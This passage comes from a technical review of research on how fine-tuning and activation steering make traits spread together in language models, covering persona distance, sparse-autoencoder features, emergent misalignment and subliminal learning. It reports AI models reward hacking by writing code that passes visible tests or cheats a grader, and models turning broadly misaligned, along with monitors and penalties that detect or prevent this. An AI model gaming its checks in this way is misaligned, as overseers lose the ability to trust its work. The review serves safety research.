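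The other behaviors were sycophancy, shorter reasoning and reward hacking, which here meant writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem. The correlation between distance and narrowness, averaged over the four behaviors, was 0.72 in Qwen3-4B and 0.59 in Llama-3.1-8B. The rank correlations, which are closer to the measure Hunter and colleagues used, were 0.60 and 0.47.

Zhao and colleagues also changed the distance to see whether the spread would change. In one experiment, they first trained the model, with no system prompt, to mention goblins. This moved other prompts closer to the default, and behaviors later trained under those prompts spread more widely. For example, the narrowness of sycophancy fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points.

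In another, they trained the model under a "playful mentor" prompt to reproduce the replies it would give to web text under a different prompt. They then trained the three behaviors below, again under the playful mentor prompt.

| First stage of training | Distance from default | Goblin narrowness | Sycophancy narrowness | Reward-hacking narrowness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0221 | 61.9 | 26.0 | 18.5 |
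| Mentor imitates default | 0.0014 | 51.3 | 5.6 | −0.1 |
| Mentor imitates amnesiac | 0.0100 | 58.9 | 14.0 | 10.3 |
| Mentor imitates competitor | 0.0137 | 55.0 | 13.3 | 11.6 |
| Echo imitates amnesiac | 0.0211 | 62.4 | 16.9 | 26.0 |

Imitating the default gave the smallest distance and the widest spread for all three behaviors. This is better evidence than the correlations, because the researchers changed the distance themselves. But distance isn't the whole explanation, since training with two prompts unrelated to the mentor (the last row) reduced the narrowness of sycophancy by nine points while hardly changing the distance.

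If behaviors spread through the default persona, protecting that persona should contain them. Zhao and colleagues tried this with a regularizer, an extra penalty during training. For SFT, it is the KL divergence of the fine-tuned model from the original under the default prompt:

total loss = loss on the examples under *s* + KL(original ‖ fine-tuned) under the default prompt

In Qwen3-4B, the penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39.4% to 4.5%, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly. Another experiment used a version of the penalty with GRPO on programming problems whose grader the model could cheat. The model cheated in 42% to 55% of replies without the penalty, depending on the prompt, and in at most 0.2% with it. It also kept most of its gain in accuracy under the training prompt. The penalty works on replies instead of activations, so these results support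 the idea of a shared default persona more than the distance formula.

Zhao and colleagues warn that their distance can rank contexts by how narrow a behavior will stay, but isn't calibrated to predict how far the behavior will spread.

### Most training moves the model the same way

Hunter and colleagues compared how training for different traits changes a model's activations. They used an earlier version of their experiment, with 24 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each trained for one trait. For each copy, they averaged the change in activations from the base model over 50 neutral prompts and called the result a fine-tune direction.

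All 276 pairs of the 24 directions had positive cosines, between 0.09 and 0.84. Much of this similarity came from a common axis, which accounted for about half of each direction's length. With this axis removed, traits that behaved as opposites were no more opposed in activation space than randomly chosen pairs (*p* = 0.68). Of the six groups of traits found in the models' behavior, only empathy reappeared in the activations more clearly than chance would explain.

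The result comes from one small base model, and neutral prompts may give a spiteful model few chances to differ from a kind one. The directions also come from models that had already finished training, so the result doesn't test whether directions can predict changes in advance. But it is evidence against the assumption that training for a trait moves the model mainly along a direction specific to that trait. If the movements measured after training don't reflect which traits are opposites, measuring earlier is unlikely to improve predictions.

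Nghiem and colleagues found some trait directions that were partly opposed. Directions for desirable traits such as honesty had average cosines of −0.20 to −0.45 with those for power-seeking, sycophancy and confidence, depending on the model. The two studies are compatible because they compute directions from different comparisons. A trait direction compares two sets of prompts, so any effect common to both cancels out. A fine-tune direction compares a model before and after fine-tuning, so it includes all the effects of training, including the shared drift.

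Nghiem and colleagues then tracked how fine-tuning moved four models along their seven trait directions. They trained each model three times on each of four datasets: insecure code, bad medical advice, mathematics, and a mostly harmless mixture with some replies to harmful requests. A single axis accounted for 78.6% of the variation among the 48 runs (65.5% in an earlier version of the paper). Movement along this axis mostly meant less harmlessness, less helpfulness and more power-seeking.

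The 78.6% overstates the common axis because the seven directions overlap. In simulations with random movements of the same size, the 95th percentile for the share of variation along one axis was 54.5%. A common axis remained in the real data after adjustment for the overlap, and it accounted for 56.9% of the variation across the models and between 67% and 98% within each one.

In two of the four models, Llama and Gemma, training on mathematics moved the state in nearly the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far. The distance the state moves isn't a reliable sign of danger either. The researchers trained matched models on dangerous and harmless advice about extreme sports. The harmless advice moved Llama's state 72% as far as the dangerous advice did, yet none of the models trained on harmless advice gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time.

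The smaller differences between runs still contain useful information. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor that estimates the rate of misaligned answers from a model's position along all seven directions. It missed 1.8% of dangerous checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) and gave false alarms on 2.0% of safe ones. A monitor that used only the main axis missed 18.9% of dangerous checkpoints. One that used a single persona vector for evil missed 3.7%, but gave false alarms on 25.5% of safe checkpoints. A monitor that used seven directions for unrelated concepts, such as humor and formality, missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, so the choice of traits matters.

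The monitor detected misalignment rather than predicting it. It was trained on other runs with known outcomes, and it typically flagged a run at the same checkpoint where misaligned answers became common.

The training method can also affect which way a model moves. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) compares full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. Training on insecure code moved the model toward a misalignment direction with LoRA but away from it with full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on secure code also moved it away. Nghiem and colleagues found that the two methods moved smaller models in similar directions on dangerous data, with cosines of at least 0.91, so the reversal may not be general. A cosine calculated before training can't predict such a reversal, because the cosine is the same for both methods.

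### Removing the common axis

A common axis raises every cosine. Suppose two directions have length 1 and each has a component *c* along the axis. If *r* is the cosine between what remains of them after removing the axis, then

cosine = *c*² + (1 − *c*²) × *r*

In the experiment by Hunter and colleagues, the axis made up an average of 52% of each direction's length, so *c*² is about 0.27. If every direction had this average component, two traits with nothing else in common would have a cosine of 0.27, and two that were otherwise exact opposites would have a cosine of −0.46. Removing the axis would change the lowest cosine from 0.09 to −0.25 and the highest from 0.84 to 0.78. A pair with a raw cosine of 0.09 can therefore be mildly opposed, and a raw cosine of 0.27 is not evidence that two traits are related.

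Removing the axis can also distort the comparison between traits. When the axis is the average direction, the remainders must add up to zero, so *n* remainders of equal length have an average pairwise cosine of −1/(*n* − 1). With 24 traits, that is −0.04, which hardly matters, but with three it is −0.5. With two it is always −1, so any two traits compared on their own this way will appear to be perfect opposites.

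The result also depends on which other traits are in the set. If most of the 24 traits were harmful, the average direction would include much of what harmful traits have in common, and removing it would make spite and power-seeking look less related than they are. Training on neutral data would give a better estimate of the axis, because the drift would then come from fine-tuning and not from the choice of traits.

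Removing the common axis also calls for care because the axis may correspond to real changes in behavior. Shared drift makes up a good part of SFT spillover, so a forecast without the axis may leave out much of what a developer wants to know. One solution is to forecast the drift separately and use the adjusted cosine only for the remaining change.

Overlap between particular traits can also matter. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) made the directions for personality traits completely independent of one another, but they then had much less effect on the model's behavior. It ultimately separated only the pairs with cosines above 0.5.

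### A more favorable test

In steering, researchers add a trait's direction to the model's activations while it writes its reply. This moves the activations along that direction by construction, so researchers don't have to assume that training would do so. The cosine should therefore be most likely to predict side effects in this setting.

Ong, Sim and colleagues ran this test on three models and 67 behaviors, such as thoroughness, refusal and expressing uncertainty, in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026). They steered each model toward about 50 of the behaviors at five strengths and had an LLM judge score the replies for all 67. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of steered and scored behaviors showed a significant side effect. The cosine between two behaviors' directions explained at most 19% of the variance in side effects, a correlation of about 0.44. The best of five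 other similarity measures explained up to 23%, but the best measure differed between models.

Cosine similarity mispredicts some effects partly because it is symmetric, so it gives the same prediction for how steering toward trait A affects trait B as for the reverse. In 18% to 26% of pairs where steering toward each trait affected the other, the two effects had opposite signs. For example, steering Gemma-3-4B toward thoroughness made it admit uncertainty more often, but steering it toward admitting uncertainty made it less thorough.

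After researchers add a direction at one layer, later layers transform it before it affects the reply. Ong and colleagues estimated this transformation from ordinary text and used it to predict whether each major side effect would raise or lower a behavior. Their predictions were right 68% to 78% of the time. The method can forecast one effect of behavior A on behavior B and a different effect of B on A, but they tested it only on steering.

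The cosine was particularly bad at predicting how steering affects refusal. Ong and colleagues found no positive correlation between a steering direction's effect on refusal and its cosine with the direction for refusing harmful requests. Developers sometimes treat a low value of this cosine as a sign that steering is safe.

A smaller study also found that the similarity between directions didn't match the similarity between their effects. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, steered models to admit when a hint in the question might have influenced their answer. In Gemma-3 12B, a direction from one set of questions also worked on other sets, although it didn't resemble the directions from those sets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, directions from different sets were moderately similar but had little effect on two of the three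 sets.

Some directions also track their own traits poorly, which limits how well they can predict change in a second trait. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) reuses the persona vectors of Chen and colleagues. The impoliteness direction scored 0.98 at separating contemptuous replies from others, where 0.5 is chance, but the reversed sycophancy direction scored only 0.57 at recognizing replies that pushed back against the user.

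The cosine is still of some use despite these results. In fine-tuning, Liu and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.45 for their best internal measure, which is about as strong as the relationship Ong and colleagues found for steering.

### Directions that cause misalignment

A direction can contribute to joint change even if its cosine with other directions predicts little. Nadaf extracted a small set of directions for recklessness from Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training. Removing them from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions made no difference. Adding the recklessness directions to the model before fine-tuning raised the rate to as much as 45.4%.

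This is good evidence that the model already had something that harmful training later used. It is weaker evidence that these directions link the narrow habit to the broad one, because removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow habit. Perhaps the model couldn't learn from the examples without them.

A direction's label doesn't reliably predict its effect, either. Aneja and colleagues found that removing a direction labeled "evil" raised the rate of misaligned answers above 40%, while strengthening it cut the rate to below 3%, the opposite of what the label suggests.

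Nadaf also tried to predict misalignment by calculating how the first training update on a dataset would change the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to 75 groups of questions. These estimates correlated at 0.77 to 0.80 with the changes he measured later, up to 375 steps into training. But most of that correlation arose because answers to some questions changed more easily than others, whichever dataset he used. The first update on harmless chat pushed the model toward misaligned answers slightly more than the first update on insecure code did.

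## Do shared sparse-autoencoder features predict joint change?

Researchers must name a trait before they can compute an activation direction for it. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead splits activations into features without using named traits, and researchers work out afterwards what each feature represents. If training for two traits strengthens the same features, or features that lie close together, that could explain why the traits change together, including traits that nobody had named.

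### From an activation to a list of features

An SAE is a small neural network that researchers train on the activations from one layer of a language model. Its encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, with one number per feature:

*z* = σ(*W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc)

The function σ sets most of these numbers to zero. In a ReLU SAE it removes the negative ones, and in a TopK SAE it keeps the *k* largest and removes the rest. The decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up fixed directions, one per feature, each multiplied by that feature's number:

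*ĥ* = *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + *z*₃*d*₃ + … + *b*_dec

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder to make *ĥ* as close as possible to *h*. For ReLU SAEs, training also penalizes large values in *z* to keep the number of active features small.

Suppose a model's state has two numbers and the sparse autoencoder has four features, with directions F1 = (1, 0), F2 = (0, 1), F3 = (0.8, 0.6) and F4 = (0.6, 0.8). The state (1.6, 1.2) equals 1.6 × F1 + 1.2 × F2, but it also equals 2 × F3. The second description needs one feature instead of two, so the sparse autoencoder should use it.

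Four directions can't all be at right angles in two dimensions, so some overlap. Researchers call this superposition, and they think language models rely on it heavily. Gemma-2 2B's state has 2,304 numbers, and the smallest published SAEs for it have about 16,000 features. Researchers find out what a feature represents by reading the passages that activate it most, or by having a language model summarize them.

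### Counting features or measuring angles

The simplest way to compare two traits is to count the features they share. If trait A noticeably raises features 1 to 5 and trait B noticeably raises features 4 to 7, they share two of the seven features, so their intersection over union (IoU) is 2/7, or about 0.29. IoU is 1 when both traits raise exactly the same features and 0 when they share none.

The other comparison uses the features' directions. Suppose trait A raises only F3 and trait B raises only F4. The traits share no features, so their IoU is 0, but the cosine between the two directions is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.96. Moving the model's state along F3 therefore also moves it almost as far along F4.

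A high IoU can also be misleading, because two tasks can use the same feature in opposite ways. *PULSE* (2026) uses SAE features to estimate which examples would be useful in a model's prompt. Of the features that mattered for exactly two of its four datasets, 44.1% counted in favor of an example in one dataset and against it in the other. Of those that mattered for all four, 75.0% counted in favor in some datasets and against in others.

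The count also depends on the type of SAE and the length of the lists. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026), the highest IoU between tasks that require learning from the prompt was 0.40 with a TopK SAE and 0.13 with a ReLU one. Two random lists of 200 features, drawn from 131,072, would share only 0.3 features on average, so almost any overlap exceeds chance. But features that change in every kind of fine-tuning would appear on both lists, and their overlap would reflect the general effects of fine-tuning more than a link between the two traits.

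### The toxic persona feature

The best-known study of joint change with an SAE is OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on a middle layer of GPT-4o. They ran the model on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning on bad advice, and kept the 1,000 features whose average activation rose most. Then they steered the original model toward each feature to see whether misaligned answers appeared, and the fine-tuned models away from it to see whether those answers disappeared.

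The feature with the strongest effect responds most to the speech of morally dubious characters in ordinary text, so the researchers named it the toxic persona feature. Several of the next strongest features respond to sarcasm, including satirical bad advice. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o learned to imitate such characters in pretraining. Strengthening its imitation of one such character makes the bad answers in the fine-tuning data more probable, but also makes the model behave badly in the other ways that character does.

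The rise in the toxic persona feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main comparison. The feature also gave some early warning, rising substantially when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad and the models still scored 0% for misalignment. Mild misalignment appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and at 75% for code.

This is detection more than prediction, because someone has to fine-tune the model before comparing the features. The researchers also chose the features by testing for a known kind of misalignment. When they used the fine-tuning data instead of the misalignment prompts, the toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 that rose most. But a person would have to recognize them in that list without knowing what had gone wrong.

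Features also give some indication of which traits will change. Steering with the toxic persona feature made GPT-4o recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while steering with one of the sarcasm features did reduce its accuracy. A feature for sarcasm in fiction was more active in models trained on obviously wrong advice than in models trained on subtly wrong advice, and the former gave more absurd answers. However, no fine-tuned model's mixture of bad behaviors matched the effects of any single feature. Counting shared features can also give a different result from comparing feature directions. The ten strongest features, for example, count as having nothing in common because they are separate, but their directions are much more similar than those of random features.

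Counting only the features that training strengthens misses those it weakens. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (2025) examined the features whose activation fell most after training on bad advice. The one that fell furthest is normally active at the start of every assistant reply. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models while keeping incoherence below 1%. Two traits could therefore be linked because training either one weakens the same feature.

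Another group partly replicated these findings in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice. The fine-tuning strengthened features for villains, cruelty and psychological manipulation. Removing ten such features from one layer greatly reduced the rate of misaligned answers but didn't eliminate them. Training on good medical advice also strengthened many of these features, though less, so a rise in a villain feature is hard to interpret without a control run.

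### Why close features might rise together

The toxic persona feature may rise because it helps the model produce the training answers. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Emergent Misalignment via Feature Superposition Geometry*, proposed that a harmful feature could also rise simply because it lies close to one that training strengthens. Their derivation starts by writing the activation as a sum of features, each with activation *f* and direction *d*:

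*h* ≈ *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …

Suppose fine-tuning on insecure code moves the activation a distance α along the insecure-code feature:

Δ*h* ≈ α *d*_insecure

If the SAE reads feature *j* by projecting the activation onto that feature's direction, then feature *j* changes by

Δ*f*ⱼ = ⟨*d*ⱼ, Δ*h*⟩ ≈ α⟨*d*ⱼ, *d*_insecure⟩

The angle brackets denote the inner product, which equals the cosine when both directions have length 1. If the cosine is 0.2, strengthening the insecure-code feature by 5 would raise feature *j* by 1.

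The derivation leaves out σ, so it can predict a small rise in a feature that stays at zero. Like the cosine between trait directions, it also has the weaknesses of ignoring the movement common to all fine-tuning and being symmetric.

Duan (2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, uses a similar approximation without the symmetry. If φⱼ(*h*) is the activation of feature *j* at a later layer, steering with feature *f* changes it by about α∇φⱼ(*h*) · *d*_*f*. The gradient ∇φⱼ(*h*) is the direction in which feature *j* responds most strongly, and it need not match *d*ⱼ. Duan used the formula only as motivation. The experiments strengthened 300 features in each of four models and tried to predict how many later features each one would change, but not which ones. Easily computed statistics, such as how crowded a feature's neighborhood is, gave useful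 predictions in three models and weaker ones in Gemma-2-2B, though the best statistic differed between models.

### Insecure code and toxic text

To test their idea, Minegishi and colleagues had each model read code examples and a request to classify them as secure or insecure. They recorded the SAE features at the last token and picked the 100 that best matched each label. They picked 100 toxic features similarly, from passages with very high and very low toxicity ratings. They then found each code feature's highest cosine similarity with any toxic feature and averaged the results.

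They also fine-tuned the models on each kind of code and counted misaligned answers to Betley's eight questions. The models gave no misaligned answers before fine-tuning.

| Model | Cosine with toxic features, insecure code | Cosine with toxic features, secure code | Misaligned answers after insecure code | Misaligned answers after secure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 2B | 0.209 | 0.047 | 97 | 56 |
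| Gemma-2 9B | 0.173 | 0.044 | 63 | 16 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.139 | 0.051 | 6 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.303 | 0.045 | 35 | 11 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 0.168 | 0.076 | 81 | 11 |

In every model, the insecure-code features were closer to the toxic features than the secure-code features were, and training on insecure code did more harm. The value of 0.047 for secure code in Gemma-2 2B is about what chance would give, since the highest cosine between 100 random directions in 2,304 dimensions and any given direction averages about 0.05. Fine-tuning this model on secure code still led to 56 misaligned answers, which closeness to toxic features can't explain.

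The cosine is much worse at predicting which models will become most misaligned. Among the three Gemma models, those with higher cosines gave more misaligned answers, but three models would fall into the right order by chance one time in six. Llama has the highest cosine but gave fewer than half as many misaligned answers as gpt-oss, whose cosine is little more than half of Llama's. Across all five models, the rank correlation between cosine and misaligned answers is 0.3. Subtracting each model's secure-code count, as a rough correction for drift, reduces it to 0. The models also differ in SAE and state size, both of which affect cosines.

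Comparing training datasets within one model is fairer. In Gemma-2 2B, insecure code had a cosine of 0.209 and 97 misaligned answers, bad health advice 0.254 and 297, bad career advice 0.270 and 419, and bad legal advice 0.280 and 347. The rank correlation is 0.8, but there are only four datasets, and three of them have almost equal cosines. The cosines for features from the correct versions of the same advice stayed near 0.05.

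An average cosine of 0.209 could arise because all the insecure-code features are moderately close to toxic ones, or because 17 of the 100 are the same features, with a cosine of 1, and the rest are no closer than chance. The derivation is about neighboring features, so it would hardly be needed in the second case. Because of the classification request, a model about to answer "insecure" or "incorrect" may also activate features for something being bad, which toxic passages could activate too.

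All of these tests measure the effect on only one trait, broad misalignment, so they can't show whether close features would also predict other joint changes, such as training for certainty lowering agreeableness. Zhao and Zhong's comparison covers many pairs of traits, but its six measures use output probabilities and activation directions, not SAE features.

### Filtering the training data

Minegishi and colleagues also used closeness to toxic features to choose training data. They mixed secure and insecure code examples, removed the half closest to the toxic features, and fine-tuned Gemma-2 2B on the rest. For comparison, they removed half at random or based on an LLM judge's ratings of how dangerous each example was.

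| Training data | Misaligned answers | Perplexity on insecure code |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 87 | 1.705 |
| Random half removed | 84 | 1.766 |
| Filtered by the judge | 59 | 1.820 |
| Half nearest toxic features removed | 57 | 1.760 |

Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The feature filter cut misaligned answers by 34.5%, from 87 to 57. Minegishi and colleagues describe this in their abstract as comparable to or slightly better than the judge's filtering, but in the introduction they call their filter more effective. The results support the abstract, because the two filters differ by only two misaligned answers. That is well within the variation expected from sampling replies, even before counting differences between training runs. Training on secure code alone led to 56 misaligned answers in this model, so both filters may have removed nearly all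 the harm that filtering could remove.

The judge's instructions also put it at a disadvantage. They listed violence, sexual content and criminal planning, and told it to ignore code that was merely buggy or poorly written. Much of the insecure code had flaws such as a file that anyone can read or change, which a judge following those instructions could easily pass over. A judge with a suitable prompt might do better. The feature filter has a clearer advantage in perplexity, because the model it produced still predicted insecure code about as well as the model produced by random removal.

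In Gemma-2 9B, the feature filter reduced misaligned answers from 62 to 27, compared with 53 for random removal. That comparison did not include a judge.

These filters make real forecasts, because they rank training examples before any fine-tuning. But they compare each example's activation directly with the toxic features' directions instead of counting shared features, so the SAE only supplies the directions. A toxic direction computed as an average difference, without an SAE, might have worked as well.

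### Blocking features during training

The evidence from Minegishi and colleagues is mostly correlational, as they acknowledge. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, intervened on the features themselves. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on bad financial advice and found 20 features that could both cause and reverse misalignment through steering. Then they fine-tuned the original model again with a penalty for changing those features:

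total loss = loss on the examples + λ × (squared movement of the 20 features toward misalignment)

The penalty applies only when a feature moves past its level in the original model in the harmful direction. Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the same 20 features with six kinds of flawed training data. On average, emergent misalignment fell by 93%, while the rate of incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points. The models still learned the narrow habit, and their success at it fell by only about 4%. Penalizing random features, or features chosen only because they had changed most, had a smaller effect or none. When Nadaf removed recklessness directions during training, the narrow habit disappeared as well, so Ustaomeroglu and Qu's experiment is better evidence that particular features connect the narrow habit with the broad one.

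When Ustaomeroglu and Qu trained for more epochs (passes through the data), misalignment gradually returned, even with strong penalties. They searched the same layer again and found other features that could control misalignment, and adding these to the penalty kept it lower. A fixed list of features can therefore describe how two behaviors become linked early in training but miss other ways that training can link them later. A forecast based on overlap with that list could miss them too.

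### Other seeds give other features

A seed sets the random numbers that SAE training starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their seeds and paired each feature with its closest counterpart. They counted a pair as a match if the cosine was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. Only 30% of features matched for Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, and 42% matched for the much smaller Pythia 160M, with 32,000.

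This is a serious problem for IoU. Suppose a trait raises 100 features in each of two SAEs, and 30 of them match. The trait's IoU with itself is then 30/170, or 0.18, when it should be 1. Researchers usually compare traits within one SAE, where a trait's IoU with itself is always 1, but an SAE trained with another seed could divide both traits into different features and give a different IoU between them.

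The group that partly replicated OpenAI's work fine-tuned each of its models three times with different seeds and examined every version with the same SAE. Of the 200 most strengthened features, 145 were the same across all three runs in Llama and 158 in Qwen, so fine-tuning had much the same effect on the model each time, at least for this dataset. The low agreement that Paulo and Belrose found comes instead from how an SAE divides up the activations.

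In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 features, to see which features recur. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs and unstable if it reappeared in 5% or fewer. They found that 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable. The unstable features tended to be rare and to respond to details like punctuation or fragments of words. Removing them had little effect on the SAE's accuracy or the model's predictions, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage.

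The unstable features together covered nearly the same region of activation space in every SAE, though each SAE divided that region differently, so they were not just noise. This favors measuring angles between features over counting shared ones. If one SAE represents a trait with F3 and another represents it with F4, counting gives no match, but the directions are still close. Gerasimov and colleagues did not compare traits, so this advantage remains untested.

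A ReLU SAE was more stable than the TopK version, with 81% of its features stable and only 0.3% unstable, but it captured less of the variance in the activations (83%, compared with 89%). Training the TopK SAE for longer reduced its share of unstable features, but the share leveled off at about 8%.

Training dozens of SAEs to find the stable features takes a lot of compute. In *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026) predicted stability from a single SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, their method ranked the stable one higher 87% of the time. The best single predictor was crowding, the average cosine between a feature and its ten nearest neighbors. Crowded features recurred more often than isolated ones, the opposite of what they had expected. This is encouraging for the spillover hypothesis, which predicts the largest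 side effects where features have close neighbors. However, the models were small, with at most 410 million parameters, and the share of stable features fell from 64% when the SAE used 64 features at a time to 3.4% when it used 256.

Even a stable feature may not do the same thing in every SAE. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends comparing not only the directions of two matched features but also how removing each one affects the output. In the image model it studied, more of the matched pairs had the same effect in later layers.

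Fine-tuning can also create features that an SAE trained beforehand doesn't contain. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) describes a single set of features learned jointly from a base model and versions of it trained with SFT and with reinforcement learning. SFT added many features strongly specific to the new model, while reinforcement learning mostly reused existing ones. Feature overlap measured before training may therefore predict the side effects of GRPO better than those of SFT.

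## Which measure does best on the same traits?

Researchers have tested these measures on different traits, models and kinds of training, so the results don't show which measure predicts best. Zhao and Zhong came closest to a direct comparison by testing six measures, three based on outputs and three on activations, against the same side effects. The traits they studied were simple preferences, such as a favorite color, which they trained into models through an unusual method called subliminal learning.

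### A preference hidden in numbers

Cloud and colleagues discovered subliminal learning in 2025, when a student model came to prefer owls after training only on lists of numbers generated by a teacher model with that preference. The effect can go beyond a one-word answer. In an example from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), the student answers "Purrfect! Cats, of course!" after learning from a teacher that prefers cats.

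Subliminal learning works mainly when the teacher and student start as the same model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) proposes an explanation. Telling the teacher to love owls shifts its activations in roughly one direction, which slightly changes the numbers it generates. Training on those numbers shifts the student's activations in a similar direction, which also makes the student favor owls. When the researchers removed that direction from the teacher's activations while it generated the numbers, its students picked up almost none of the preference.

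This setting avoids two problems of ordinary SFT. Lists of numbers have no tone for the student to learn along with the trait. Zhao and Zhong also read the probability of each answer directly from the model, so they needed no LLM judge to score the results.

### The transfer matrix

Zhao and Zhong trained one student for each of 30 colors, using 10,000 lists of ten two-digit numbers from a Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct teacher. With ten questions about favorite colors, they measured how much training had changed the log-probability of each of the 30 color names. The spillover from the teacher's color A to the answer B is

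*S*(A → B) = average over the questions of ln[*p*_after(B) / *p*_before(B)]

A value of 1 means that training multiplied the probability of B by about 2.7. The 30 teachers and 30 answers give a 900-cell spillover matrix, which Zhao and Zhong call a trait-transfer matrix. They made similar matrices for cities, animals and trees.

Many of the changes in the matrix have little to do with the teacher's color. Before training, the model gave blue 88.5% of the total probability it assigned to the 30 color names. Early in training, the log-probability of blue had fallen for 29 of the 30 students, while the log-probabilities of most other colors had risen. Some teachers may also change every answer more than other teachers.

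Double-centering removes both effects. It subtracts each cell's row average and column average, then adds back the average of the whole table, which would otherwise be subtracted twice. Here is an invented example with three colors:

| Teacher's color | Red | Scarlet | Blue | Row average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 8 | 5 | −4 | 3 |
| Scarlet | 6 | 4 | −4 | 2 |
| Blue | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Column average | 5 | 3 | −2 | 2 |

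For a blue teacher and the answer "red", the centered value is 1 − 1 − 5 + 2 = −3. Doing the same for every cell gives:

| Teacher's color | Red | Scarlet | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 2 | 1 | −3 |
| Scarlet | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| Blue | −3 | −2 | 5 |

The blue teacher made "red" more probable, but by much less than the other teachers did, so the centered value is negative. The scarlet teacher raised the probability of "red" more than that of "scarlet", but the two centered values are equal because teachers in general raise the probability of "red" more.

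Subtracting the column averages removes most of the shared drift described in earlier sections. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) show that this drift can hide a preference. They used GRPO to train student models that wrote invented syllables or numbers, which were scored by a judge that favored one animal. The variation in shared drift was 1.4 to 8.5 times the size of the preference signal, and they could detect the preference only by pairing each run with one whose judge favored a different animal.

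Double-centering helps isolate the links between particular traits, but it makes the comparison less like a real forecast. It doesn't penalize a measure for missing the drift, which a developer would also want to predict, and it uses averages from models that have already finished training.

### The six measures

Zhao and Zhong could calculate all six measures without training a student. Three of the measures rely on an effect called token entanglement, in which telling a model that it loves a certain number makes it more likely to name a certain color. A color's entangled numbers are the ten that make the model most likely to name that color.

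- Output-shift similarity is the cosine between the output shifts for colors A and B over the 100 two-digit numbers, after the adjustments described earlier for the average shift and for improbable numbers.
- Entangled-number divergence is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the numbers the model writes with and without the prompt for A. It treats each of B's ten entangled numbers separately and groups the other 90 together.
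- Entanglement-weighted shift multiplies the change in each number's log-probability under A by how strongly that number brings out B, then adds up the results.
- Steering takes the average difference in activations with and without the prompt for A, just before the model writes its numbers. It adds 0.3 times this direction to every layer of the untrained model while the model answers the color questions, then records how much B's log-probability rises.
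- Direction similarity is the cosine between that same direction for A and a direction that the researchers optimized to make the model answer B.
- Entangled-direction similarity is the cosine between the optimized direction for B and one optimized to produce A's most entangled number.

Zhao and Zhong trained the students in three ways. The first was SFT on the teacher's lists. The second was distillation, in which the student learns to match the teacher's probabilities for all 100 numbers instead of imitating sampled lists. The third was distillation with 100 random symbols in place of the numbers. They used each method with four kinds of preference, which gave twelve settings. The table shows each measure's lowest and highest Pearson correlation with the spillover matrix across the four kinds of preference, after double-centering both matrices.

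| Measure | SFT, numbers | Distillation, numbers | Distillation, symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output-shift similarity | 0.28 to 0.63 | 0.42 to 0.72 | 0.45 to 0.67 |
| Entangled-number divergence | −0.13 to 0.06 | −0.11 to 0.17 | 0.08 to 0.44 |
| Entanglement-weighted shift | 0.00 to 0.28 | −0.04 to 0.07 | 0.08 to 0.29 |
| Steering | 0.35 to 0.80 | 0.49 to 0.81 | 0.64 to 0.81 |
| Direction similarity | 0.28 to 0.78 | 0.46 to 0.81 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
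| Entangled-direction similarity | −0.01 to 0.07 | −0.04 to 0.15 | 0.04 to 0.21 |

Steering did better than output-shift similarity in all twelve settings, by 0.04 to 0.20. It also did better in a second model, Qwen3-VL-8B, where its correlations were 0.58 to 0.69, compared with 0.36 to 0.46 for output-shift similarity. The measures based on entanglement were weak almost everywhere. One of them is the only divergence among the measures compared, but it measures how far the prompt for A moves the model from neutral, so it can rise as much when the model moves away from B's numbers as when it moves toward them. Its poor results are therefore weak evidence about how well a divergence calculated directly between A and B would do.

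### Why steering may have an advantage here

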